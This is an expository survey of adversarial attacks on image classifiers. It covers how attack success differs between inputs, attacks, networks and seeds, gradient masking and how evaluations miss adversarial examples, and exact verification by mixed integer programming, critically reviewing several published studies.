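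## How attacks differ from one input to the next

Running several attacks lowers robust accuracy below that of the best single attack only if the attacks succeed on different images. Wei and colleagues call such differences in outcome "divergence", but they use the word for several comparisons that need to be measured separately.

### Four kinds of divergence

Let $S(x, a, m, s)$ be 1 if attack $a$, run with random seed $s$, fools model $m$ on image $x$ within a given budget, and 0 otherwise. Each kind of divergence comes from changing one of these four variables while keeping the other three fixed.

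| Divergence | What changes | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Between inputs | the image | the spread of minimum adversarial distances, or success by class |
| Between attacks | the algorithm | which attacks break the image, at what distance, and with what wrong label |
| Between models | the network | success of a new attack on each network, or transfer of one altered image |
| Between runs | the random seed | the share of runs that break the image |

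Distance from the decision boundary is more informative for comparing inputs than attack success at a single perturbation budget, because two images that both withstand an attack can be at very different distances. According to *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), this distance identifies vulnerable inputs in adversarially trained networks but means little in other networks.

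Two attacks can have the same success rate without breaking any of the same images. A better measure of their agreement is the number of images that both break divided by the number that at least one breaks. In the earlier example with four images, each attack had a success rate of 50%, but both attacks broke only one of the three images that at least one broke, so the overlap was one third.

Running a new attack on each network tests whether each is vulnerable, but not whether they are vulnerable to the same change. To test that, researchers take an image altered to fool one network and give it to the others. Two networks can both fail under every new attack and still classify most altered images differently.

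Differences between runs arise when an attack starts from a random point or searches at random, as when ten runs of the Boundary Attack on one image ended in two distinct perturbations. Let $p_x$ be the share of runs that succeed on image $x$, and $\bar{p}$ its average over all images. The variance of success then splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x(p_x)}_{\text{between inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_x(1-p_x)\big]}_{\text{between runs}}$$

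An attack with a 50% success rate has a total variance (the left side) of 0.25. If it always breaks half of the images and never the others, all of the variance is between inputs. If it instead has an independent 50% chance of breaking each image on each run, all of the variance is between runs, and an attacker who tries ten times per image can expect to break about 99.9% of them. Running the attack once per image can't distinguish these cases.

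### One attack on many digits

FGSM makes no random choices, so on a fixed network any difference in its outcome at a given step size comes from the input. The network misclassified one "1" as a "7" at a step of 0.1 and as an "8" at 0.2, but still classified it correctly at 0.05. Wei and colleagues show another "1" that was classified correctly even at 0.2. Repeating the attack on either image with the same step size would give the same result, although Wei and colleagues describe such behaviour as "non-deterministic".

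The image that withstood 0.2 is also a rare exception, because FGSM failed on only about 6 of the 1,135 "1"s at that step.

Success rates differed between digits, but the digit explains little of the variation. The formula above also works for groups of images if $p_x$ is replaced by each digit's success rate. At a step of 0.2, differences between the ten digits account for about 6% of the variance in success, and the other 94% is between images of the same digit. A table of success rates by class therefore misses most of the variation between inputs.

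The wrong labels followed a clearer pattern, and someone who knew the network could often guess them in advance. Under FGSM, the network classified 69% of the "0"s as "5", 57% of the "4"s as "8" and 52% of the "1"s as "8". Averaged over the ten digits, 73% of the wrong labels were "8", "5" or "2", while little more than 1% were "6".

A stronger attack reduces the differences in success rate between digits. When Wei and colleagues repeated the FGSM step, the gap between the most and least vulnerable digit fell from 30 percentage points after one iteration to 21 after three and 7 after five. The size of these perturbations is uncertain because the printed step size is probably a misprint. The smaller gap also doesn't prove that the digits became equally vulnerable. Once nearly every attack succeeds, the success rates are close together even if some digits still need larger perturbations than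 others to be misclassified.

Wei and colleagues report the same kind of divergence in their ImageNet tests. Two images of the same class were often misclassified into different classes, or a targeted attack succeeded on one and failed on the other. They give no counts, and the evidence must be thin, because they attacked only 100 images from a dataset with 1,000 classes. A random sample of that size would contain about five pairs of images from the same class.

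### Targeted attacks depend on the pair of classes

The targeted saliency-map attack, which sets pixels to white, turned 94.4% of the "9"s into "7"s but only 20.8% of the "7"s into "9"s. It turned 97.0% of the "0"s into "2"s but only 0.1% of the "2"s into "0"s.

Wei and colleagues suggest that attacks may succeed more often between digits that look alike. Resemblance can't explain why this attack turns a "9" into a "7" more often than the reverse, because it is the same in both directions. The direction is also surprising. MNIST digits are white on black, so this attack can only add strokes, and a person adding strokes would find it easier to turn a "7" into a "9".

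The asymmetry is still consistent with the geometry, because the two attacks start from different images, and the "9"s may lie closer to the class boundary than the "7"s do.

Averaged over the nine source digits, success ranged from 0.8% for attacks towards "0" to 66.0% for attacks towards "2". Averaged over the nine targets, it ranged from 7.6% for images of "2" to 53.4% for images of "1", so "2" was both the easiest target and the hardest source. Class matters far more when the attacker needs a particular label: if every pair of source and target counts equally, the pair accounts for about 42% of the variance in success, compared with 6% for the source digit under untargeted FGSM. More than half of the variance in the targeted attacks is still between images with the same source and target.

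### Which images a test happens to use

If inputs differ this much, an attack's measured success depends on which images a researcher picks. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues studied this in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), using transfer attacks on ImageNet. They used seven networks, from AlexNet to two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They included only the 19,025 images (38% of the validation set) that all seven networks classified correctly, to keep ordinary mistakes out of the results.

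Adversarial examples were made from every image on each of seven networks and tested on the other six, which gives 42 ordered pairs of networks. PGD examples fooled the network they were tested on 22% of the time, Carlini–Wagner examples 14%, and momentum iterative method examples 67%. Averaged over the three attacks, examples made from 585 images transferred in fewer than 5 of the 42 pairs, and examples made from 1,743 images transferred in more than 25.

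Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise to images or changed their contrast, within the same L∞ limit as their attacks (38/255). This changed the prediction of at least one network on 9,615 images, about half of the total. Adversarial examples made from these images transferred more often than those made from the rest. Some of the apparent success of transfer attacks may therefore come from images that are easily misclassified after any large change.

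Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 of the images at random and repeated this 10,000 times. The transfer rate for a pair of networks differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between the lowest and highest draws. They conclude that even random samples can produce conflicting results.

However, sampling error alone would produce about the same range. If the true rate is 50%, a sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and the highest and lowest rates among 10,000 such samples should be nearly eight standard errors apart, or about 12 points. Two independent samples would differ by more than about 4 points only one time in twenty. Researchers comparing attacks can avoid this error by running them all on the same images.

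Non-random image selection is a greater danger. Ozbulak and colleagues sorted images by the ratio of the second-largest probability to the largest, which measures how close the network is to a different answer before any attack. Attacks on images with a high ratio transferred more often and needed smaller perturbations. A researcher who tests an attack only on images that the network classifies confidently will therefore underestimate its success rate, however many images they use.

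### Predicting difficulty before the attack

The probability ratio is a measure of the margin in another form. For the two largest logits,

$$\frac{p_{(2)}}{p_{(1)}} = e^{-(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})}$$

so a lead of 2 gives a ratio of 0.14, and a lead of 0.5 gives 0.61. For PGD, the ratio had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of successful transfers and −0.64 with the L2 distance needed. The strongest correlation in the study, −0.66, was with the L∞ distance under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Even this leaves more than half of the variance in distance unexplained by a linear prediction. Ozbulak and colleagues also found the ratio more reliable for spotting easy images than hard ones.

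*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization* (2026) summarises a more direct approach from 2023, in which Raina and Gales predict whether an attack within a given perturbation range can succeed on an individual image. The 2026 paper studies attacks that stop an object detector from detecting people. It proposes a score, Quad-CLEVER, based on the detector's response to the unaltered image, which does not require a second network trained on the results of earlier attacks.

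Its target is the effort of the search. An attack might need many steps to find a small perturbation on one image and only a few to find a large one on another, so ranking images by effort may not give the same order as ranking them by distance.

### What different attacks leave in the same image

Attacks with the same goal can leave recognisably different perturbations. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to identify which of five attacks had produced an image, or whether the image was unaltered. The attacks were PGD, DeepFool, two versions of Carlini–Wagner and a patch attack. These are the shares of correct answers on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels:

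| What the network received | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The image alone | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| The image and its true perturbation | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| The image and an estimated perturbation | 94.2% | 85.5% |

A defender sees only the altered image, not the perturbation. Souri and colleagues therefore estimated the perturbation by training a second network to reconstruct the original image, then subtracting the reconstruction from the altered image. The training rewarded reconstructions that were close to the original in pixels and in the features other networks extract, and that a classifier labeled the same way. It also rewarded estimated perturbations that made the attack easy to identify.

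The high totals don't establish that each algorithm has its own signature, because the attacks also differed in norm, size and shape. The patch attack changed only a square 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide, while PGD could alter the whole image. With estimated perturbations, the network recognised 99.9% of the patch examples on CIFAR-10 but only 74.1% of those from the L∞ version of Carlini–Wagner, and the Carlini–Wagner figure fell to 57.7% on Tiny ImageNet. A stricter test would compare algorithms attacking the same classifier with the same norm and perturbation budget.

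*SHERLOC* (2026), which also tries to infer properties of an attacker from observed attacks, criticises earlier methods on similar grounds, because they usually cover particular families of attack within an Lp limit and make strong assumptions about how the attacker searches. Success on five known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defender could identify an unfamiliar one.

Souri and colleagues also looked for differences inside the classifier. For each altered image, they computed how strongly the loss depends on each filter's weights and compared this with the filter's usual value. PGD, the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner and the patch attack mostly affected the last layers. DeepFool affected the earlier layers, and the L∞ version of Carlini–Wagner affected nearly all of them.

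These profiles are averages over a whole test set, so they describe typical effects but don't show whether attacks disagree on a particular image. Two attacks with distinct perturbations could still succeed on exactly the same images, an overlap of 100%. Even if an attack has a recognisable signature, then, running it alongside another attack, or defending against both, may not change the outcome.

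### The same attack on different networks

To measure divergence between models, Wei and colleagues trained MNIST networks with different settings and ran the targeted saliency-map attack anew on each. They varied the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, and the size of the feature maps, the outputs of the network's filters. The most vulnerable source digits and the easiest targets were:

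| Network | Source digits | Target digits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard size, 10 epochs | 1, 9 | 2, 3, 8 |
| Standard size, 1 epoch | 1 | 8 |
| Standard size, 30 epochs | 1, 6 | 2, 4, 5 |
| Half-size feature maps | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Double-size feature maps | 1, 9 | 2, 8 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of attacks is "inconsistent and unpredictable" across settings and frameworks. The table supports only part of that claim. "1" is among the most vulnerable sources in every row, and "2" is among the easiest targets in four of the five. The other digits change from row to row, and the number of epochs had a larger effect than the size of the feature maps.

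Wei and colleagues also report only one network per setting. Two networks trained with identical settings can differ because training starts from random weights. Without several networks per setting, a change in the ranking could come from chance rather than from the extra epochs.

Wei and colleagues then ran untargeted FGSM on networks from four software frameworks. The TensorFlow and Theano networks were more vulnerable than the Caffe and Torch ones, and the most vulnerable digits in Caffe were very different from those in Torch. The software itself probably did not cause these differences, because any two frameworks should compute the same gradient from the same weights and preprocessing, apart from rounding. Wei and colleagues mention that the frameworks' implementations use different network structures.

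A hidden difference in preprocessing could by itself decide how the frameworks rank. Suppose the code for one framework divides every pixel value by 0.3 before passing it to the network, and the attack takes a step of 0.2 on these rescaled values. The original pixels then change by only 0.06. On the TensorFlow network, FGSM mostly failed at a step of 0.05 and mostly succeeded at 0.2.

Wei and colleagues suggest that Torch's low success rate may be due to FGSM changing every pixel by the same amount. But FGSM did this for all four networks, so it could explain the difference only if Torch's gradients were less suited to this method. Wei and colleagues don't test that separately.

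### The case studies in Wei's thesis

*Adversarial Resilient and Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (Wei, 2022) presents this work again as three case studies, on untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and training settings, followed by the framework comparison. The first case study contains new results, from FGSM with a step of 0.3. The results in the other two are largely those from 2018.

On this network, FGSM succeeded on 75.2% of the "9"s and 22.1% of the "6"s. In 2018, with the smaller step of 0.2, it had succeeded on 99.1% of the "9"s and 95.9% of the "6"s. The "6" went from the third most vulnerable digit to the most resistant, and the rank correlation between the two rankings of the ten digits is only about 0.3.

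The wrong labels also changed. In 2018, 34% of the "9"s became "2"s, compared with 1% in the thesis, and 5% became "4"s, compared with 43% in the thesis. The longer step may have contributed to the change in labels, but it can't easily explain the much lower success rates, which suggests that the networks differed.

The targeted attack's success rate varied just as much. In the 2018 results, which Wei reprints, attempts to get each digit classified as the next one (a 3 as a 4, for example) succeeded 19% of the time on average. The group's evaluation of 15 attacks lists 72% for the same attack and the same kind of target on MNIST. The settings may have differed, for instance in how many pixels the attack could change, but the gap is still a reason not to treat any of these tables as a description of the attack alone.

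All of these tests used small networks, low-resolution images of digits and two early attacks. They show that outcomes can vary between images and between networks, but the rates and rankings are unlikely to carry over to large networks or to attacks that search more thoroughly.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) provide the control that the comparison of training settings lacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they attacked one network and tested the successful examples on four others with the same architecture and training procedure but different random seeds. They ran 100 steps of targeted PGD on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

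They averaged the four networks' probabilities and measured how far this average, $\tilde{f}$, moved between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$:

$$\text{JS}_\Delta = \frac{d\big(\tilde{f}(x),\, \tilde{f}(x')\big)}{\text{mean } d \text{ between unaltered images of the two classes}}$$

The function $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two lists of probabilities are identical. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when no class has a positive probability in both lists. A score near 0 means that the other networks' outputs barely changed, so the example exploits a weakness specific to the attacked network. A score near 1 means that their outputs changed about as much as they would for a real image of the other class. If their average output moved from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), the distance would be 0.56.

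On ordinary networks, a large share of the examples made with small budgets had scores close to zero. Above a certain budget, most examples also affected the other networks. Adversarially trained networks showed the same shift, but only at much larger budgets, about 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on SVHN.

How much models disagree depends on the perturbation budget as well as on the models. Networks trained from different seeds can disagree about many examples when the perturbations are faint but mostly agree when they are stronger.

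Crawford and colleagues caution that the examples probably lie on a continuum rather than in two distinct groups. The score also relies on networks trained from different seeds learning similar decision boundaries. If performance varies greatly between training runs, a low score could reflect general differences between the networks rather than a peculiarity of the one under attack.

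## Why attacks disagree about the same input

For a given model, an image has one minimum adversarial distance in each norm, regardless of the attack. If two attacks use the same norm and budget and only one fools the model, the other has missed an adversarial example. Attacks in different norms can disagree even when both searches are perfect.

### One distance, one answer

An adversarial example exists within a budget exactly when the budget is at least as large as the image's minimum distance. A perfect attack would find an adversarial example whenever one exists within the budget, so all perfect attacks with the same norm and budget would break the same images. If an image's minimum L∞ distance is 0.02, every perfect L∞ attack succeeds on it with a budget of 8/255 (0.031), and none succeeds with 4/255 (0.016).

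A successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial example, because anyone can feed the altered image to the model and check the label. But even if ten attacks fail, they may all have missed an adversarial example that exists. Counting an image as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it therefore never overstates how vulnerable the model is.

The argument applies only to attacks that solve the same problem. In a targeted attack, each target class has its own minimum distance. A universal perturbation can fail on one image even if the search for it worked correctly. If the model behaves randomly, each perturbation of an image has some probability of causing an error, so the image has no single minimum distance. An attack can also find the point with the highest cross-entropy and still fail, because the model may classify that point correctly.

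Perfect attacks can also produce different labels and confidences for the same input, even when they agree that it is vulnerable. Consider a model with two pixels, a true class and two rivals, A and B. The true class's margin over A has the gradient (3, 4), and its margin over B has the gradient (5, 0). For input P, these margins are 1.0 and 0.9. With an L∞ budget of 0.2, darkening both pixels changes the margins to −0.4 and −0.1, and the model predicts A with a probability of 41%. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second changes them to 1.2 and −0.1, and the model predicts B with a probability of 46%.

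### When the norms differ

In a linear model with two classes and no pixel limits, the distance is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The weights are the same for every image, so all norms rank the images in the same order. With the weights (3, 4), the L∞ distance is always 5/7 of the L2 distance. An attack with an L2 budget of 0.35 therefore breaks the same images as one with an L∞ budget of 0.25. With other pairs of budgets, one attack may break more images than the other, but it also breaks every image the other does.

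The three-class model behaves differently. Input Q has margins of 2.0 over A and 0.8 over B:

| Input | L2 distance to A | L2 distance to B | L∞ distance to A | L∞ distance to B | Minimum in L2 | Minimum in L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.143 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.143 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.286 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Q is easier to attack than P in L2 but harder in L∞. A perfect L2 attack with a budget of 0.17 breaks only Q, while a perfect L∞ attack with a budget of 0.15 breaks only P. Neither attack misses an adversarial example within its budget. The change of norm also changes P's nearest rival from B to A.

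The order reverses because changing every pixel by the same amount gives the same L∞ distance as changing just one by that amount, which helps an L∞ attacker when many pixels affect the margin. Both pixels affect the margin over A, but only one affects the margin over B. For any model with $d$ pixel values, the L2 distance lies between one and $\sqrt{d}$ times the L∞ distance, and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for CIFAR-10. Two images with the same L2 distance can therefore have very different L∞ distances.

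The same inequality shows that some disagreements between L2 and L∞ attacks can't be due to the difference in norms. A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.03 can't change any pixel by more than 0.03, so it fits within an L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). If an L2 attack fools the model with such a perturbation, an L∞ attack with that budget that fails on the same image has missed a perturbation that works.

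Pixel limits also affect the distances, even with two classes. The two-pixel model with the score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.6$ gives both (0.6, 0.3) and (0.973, 0.02) a score of 0.4. The L2 distance of (0.6, 0.3) is 0.08. The other image's second pixel is almost black and can only be darkened by 0.02, so the attacker has to darken the first pixel more, and the distance rises to 0.109. An attack that ignores the limit would compute a step of 0.08 and then clip the result, which leaves a score of 0.18, so the class doesn't change.

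### Gradients that give no direction

When a model is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero. An attack that follows this gradient then fails on the images the model is most confident about, however close their nearest adversarial examples are. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, makes models this confident. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, attacked 100 images on a network trained this way. The network still classified 99 correctly under APGD with cross-entropy but none under APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio, so the first attack had missed adversarial examples that existed for all 99.

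This is a case of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. They found three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defence changes the network or the input at random.
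- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes an input through a network many times in sequence.

Rounding the input is one way to shatter gradients. Suppose a defender rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before it enters the two-pixel model. A tiny change to the image (0.6, 0.7) then has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. But darkening both pixels by 0.26 gives (0.34, 0.44), which rounds to (0.3, 0.4) and has a score of −0.1. Without rounding, the attacker had to darken them by 0.286, so the defence makes the model slightly easier to fool even though it stops the gradient attack.

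Athalye and his co-authors get around such steps with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence, including the rounding, to compute the output. To compute the gradient, it replaces the rounding with a smooth function that gives similar results, here one that returns the pixel unrounded. The gradient becomes (3, 4) again and the attack darkens both pixels. Using the smooth function for the output as well works far less well, because the attack is then optimised against a different model.

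Against randomised defences, attackers average the gradient over many random draws, as designers of printed attacks do with simulated views. When a defence's repeated steps make gradients vanish or explode, attackers search over another variable so that they don't have to differentiate through those steps.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences, presented at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to 9% or less and that of the seventh to 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the defences add. Earlier attacks had failed on the same images because of how they searched for adversarial examples.

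### Gradients that lead the wrong way

A gradient can be accurate and still point away from every adversarial example, because it describes only how the logits respond to very small changes in the image. Suppose an attacker can brighten or darken an image by up to 2 units, and let $t$ be the change in brightness, with negative values for darkening. The rival class's logit is $2 - t$. The true class's logit falls linearly from 3.2 to 2.8 between $t = -0.1$ and $t = 0.1$ and is constant elsewhere. At $t = 0$, the true class's logit falls faster than the rival's as the image brightens, so an attack that follows the gradient brightens the image. However, the rival overtakes the true class only when the image is darkened by more than 1.2 units.

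The true class begins with a lead of 1. Brightening the image reduces the lead to 0.9 at $t = 0.1$, but after that the lead grows, so an attack that minimizes the lead gets stuck near $t = 0.1$. Darkening first increases the lead to 1.1, but beyond $t = -1.2$ the model misclassifies the image. An attack that only raises the rival's logit would darken the image from the start and succeed.

In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe this pattern, in which one logit's gradient outweighs the other's and determines the direction. They measure it on the pixels where the two logits' gradients call for opposite changes. At each of these pixels, the larger change sets the sign of the sum. They total the net changes in each logit's favor, and the imbalance ratio is the ratio of the two totals. Suppose raising the rival's logit calls for changing two pixels by (−1, 2), and lowering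 the true class's logit calls for (3, −1). The sum is (2, 1). The net change is 2 in the true class's favor at the first pixel and 1 in the rival's favor at the second, so the imbalance ratio is 2.

Their margin decomposition attack spends its first 20 steps on only one of the two logits, alternating between restarts, and the remaining 80 on the full margin. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent, for five of the 17 defences they tested:

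| Defence | PGD | APGD with the ratio loss | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.3 | 51.2 | 44.7 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.5 | 60.7 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.2 | 46.4 | 39.4 | 36.6 |
| Feature scattering | 69.4 | 51.8 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1 | 52.9 | 45.1 | 36.5 |

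On the network trained with adversarial interpolation, PGD failed and AutoAttack succeeded on at least 3,659 of the 10,000 test images. Both attacks used the same norm and budget, so PGD missed an adversarial example for each of these images. Of the two simple attacks, PGD was stronger against standard adversarial training but weaker against the other four defences, so neither loss is safe to use alone. Margin decomposition also missed adversarial examples for many images in the last three rows, where a version that targeted each wrong class in turn lowered accuracy to 37.0%, 36.7% and 37.5%.

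Ma and colleagues trace much of the imbalance to label smoothing, which trains the network to give the true class a probability below 1 and split the rest equally among the other classes. This flattens the gradients of those other classes. When they added label smoothing to standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.2% under PGD but fell from 44.7% to 44.5% under margin decomposition. The apparent gain came from images on which PGD now got stuck before finding an adversarial example.

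The imbalance ratio is a warning sign but doesn't measure robustness. One defence had a higher ratio than two others but was 11 and 34 points more robust. The ratio describes the gradients at the original image, and these can become balanced during the attack.

### Stopping too early and losing the result

An attack may also be moving towards an adversarial example but stop before reaching one. Pang and colleagues used only ten steps of PGD to test a defence that combines several different networks. In Pintor's repetition of the test, robust accuracy was 48% with ten steps and 0% with 100.

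Some attacks find an adversarial example and then discard it. Pintor and colleagues found that the versions of PGD in four widely used libraries returned the last image, even when an earlier one had fooled the model and the last one didn't. When they repeated the original test of Xiao's defence, this happened on 23% of the images. Such a failure is caused by the code rather than by the image or the search.

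### Signs of a failed search

Some disagreements reveal a fault in an attack because perfect attacks could never produce them. Athalye and colleagues list two checks for such faults besides those on growing budgets and gradient-free attacks described earlier. An iterative attack should never do worse than a single step, because it can reach the same images. Trying 100,000 random points in the ball should also never find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. They caution that these checks don't always detect gradient masking.

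Comparing attacks can't reveal a failure that they all share. Pintor and colleagues therefore look at the run itself and check for six failures:

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | the gradient is zero or can't be computed | approximate the faulty component |
| Noisy gradient | within a distance of 0.001, the loss varies by 10% or more on average | average over random changes |
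| Discarded success | the final image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | return the best image |
| Unfinished search | in the last ten steps, the best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range | take more or larger steps |
| Wrong model | the image fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the real one | include every part of the defence |
| Dead end | the attack fails even without a budget | change the loss |

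The last sign is conclusive about the search, because an attacker without a budget can always succeed.

They applied the remedies to seven defences, with 100 images for each. The robust accuracies are in percent:

| Defence | Original test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Xiao's noisy-gradient network | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
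| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Pang's ensemble | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Extra class for rejected inputs | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

For JPEG compression, the first three figures come from attacks on the undefended network. The cross-entropy loss failed against distillation and the ratio loss failed against the detector, so which of the two looks stronger depends on the defence. The ratio loss also did badly against the model with an extra rejection class. That model gives nearly equal scores to inputs far from its training data, so the denominator of the ratio is close to zero.

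Their verdict on six newer defences is less convincing. They checked ten images per model and call the evaluations unreliable because APGD, with no limit on perturbation size, got stuck on two to ten of them. But an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search effectively when perturbations are limited to 8/255. Carmon and colleagues trained one of the six networks with extra unlabelled images. Ma and colleagues measured its robust accuracy as 62.0% under PGD and 59.6%, only 2.4 points lower, under the much stronger AutoAttack.

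Pintor and colleagues also stress that the absence of all six signs doesn't rule out a better attack. Only a proof can do that.

### How exact verification works

A verifier searches for a proof that a ball around an image contains no adversarial example. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or an adversarial example, while an incomplete one may return neither.

Complete verifiers use the structure of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and finding the best perturbation is a routine problem. But units can switch on or off inside the ball, and if $k$ units can switch, there are up to $2^k$ combinations.

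Many units can't switch between on and off within the budget. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.1$, and the budget keeps $x_1$ between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.6 and 0.8. The result lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so the unit is always on. If the constant were −0.7, the result would lie between −0.5 and 0.1, and the unit would be unstable, meaning it could be either on or off.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable unit a switch $a$ that is 0 or 1. If its input $v$ lies between $l$ and $u$, its output $o$ must satisfy

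$$o \leq v - l(1-a), \quad o \geq v, \quad o \leq u\,a, \quad o \geq 0$$

With $a = 1$ these conditions force $o = v$, and with $a = 0$ they force $o = 0$. A standard solver then searches the switch settings, discarding large groups without checking each one. Tjeng and his co-authors first use fast interval arithmetic, as in the example above, and then use a slower method that gives tighter bounds only for units that interval arithmetic cannot settle.

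### How far attacks fall short of the true minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with exact distances on MNIST. Their network had fewer than 100 hidden units and an accuracy of 97%. They took ten digits and aimed each at all nine wrong classes, which gives 90 runs per setting. Starting from the attack's result, they repeatedly asked a complete verifier, Reluplex, whether a smaller perturbation existed, until they knew the minimum to within 0.001. These are the averages over the runs that finished:

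| Training and norm | Runs finished | Carlini–Wagner distance | Exact distance | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the third row because so few runs finished. The first row is also selective, because it leaves out the 52 of 90 runs that did not finish. The attack's average distance was 0.063 over all 90 runs, which implies an average of about 0.078 for the unfinished ones. The 11.6% figure therefore describes the images closest to the boundary.

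In many runs, the exact distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards the true solution, gradient descent found it, but moving the image randomly helped little. Restarting an attack from random points is therefore unlikely to help much with this kind of failure.

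When the attack did badly for one wrong class, it often did badly for others on the same image. For a "9" on the adversarially trained network, the exact L∞ distances were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. Someone who ran only the attack would conclude that this digit was unusually robust in every direction, but part of that apparent robustness came from the attack repeatedly starting its search in the wrong direction.

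*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) points out that an attack that always overestimated the distance by 10% would be as useful as an exact one, because researchers could correct for it. No single correction would have worked for Carlini's runs, because the gaps varied widely.

Exact distances can also show that a defence moves the boundary. In the 35 L∞ runs that finished on both networks, adversarial training increased the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165. In seven of those runs, however, the minimum distance decreased, by 12.8% on average. Because the distances are exact, a weak attack cannot explain either change.

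### Which images PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on the full MNIST test set, which took about ten hours on eight processors. The table covers four networks of the same design, each with 4,804 units and trained for provable robustness at the L∞ budget shown. The error includes images the network misclassifies without an attack. The last column gives the share of correctly classified but breakable images that PGD fails to break.

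| Budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.1, PGD missed 27 images, failing to find adversarial examples that existed within that budget. Every other image that withstood it is robust at 0.1, meaning that no attack can succeed within that budget. At 0.4, PGD missed 976 images. A stronger attack might have missed fewer, but without the exact figures nobody could have told the missed images from the robust ones.

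PGD mostly failed on images whose minimum distance was just below the budget. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds only if it starts in a region from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example, and they expect that region to be small when few adversarial examples lie within the budget. In the two-pixel model, the image (0.6, 0.7) has a minimum distance of 0.286, and only about one in 860 of the images within a budget of 0.3 fools the model. With a budget of 0.4, about one in 21 does. In a linear model, the gradient leads to these adversarial examples from every starting point, but in a nonlinear model it may not.

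Attacks should therefore disagree most about images whose nearest adversarial example lies close to the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues note that this also suggests a way to fake robustness. A network trained so that many of its adversarial examples lie just inside the budget would do well against PGD but still be vulnerable.

### How large a network can be

Exact verification can be slow with any known method, and approximating the distance doesn't solve this. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius unless P = NP.

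In practice, verification time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the total number of units. Tjeng's verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on the provably trained network with a budget of 0.1, where 121 units were unstable on average. On an adversarially trained network that also had 4,804 units, 546 were unstable and the average time was 136 seconds. The verifier left 3% of the images undecided after its limit of 20 minutes each.

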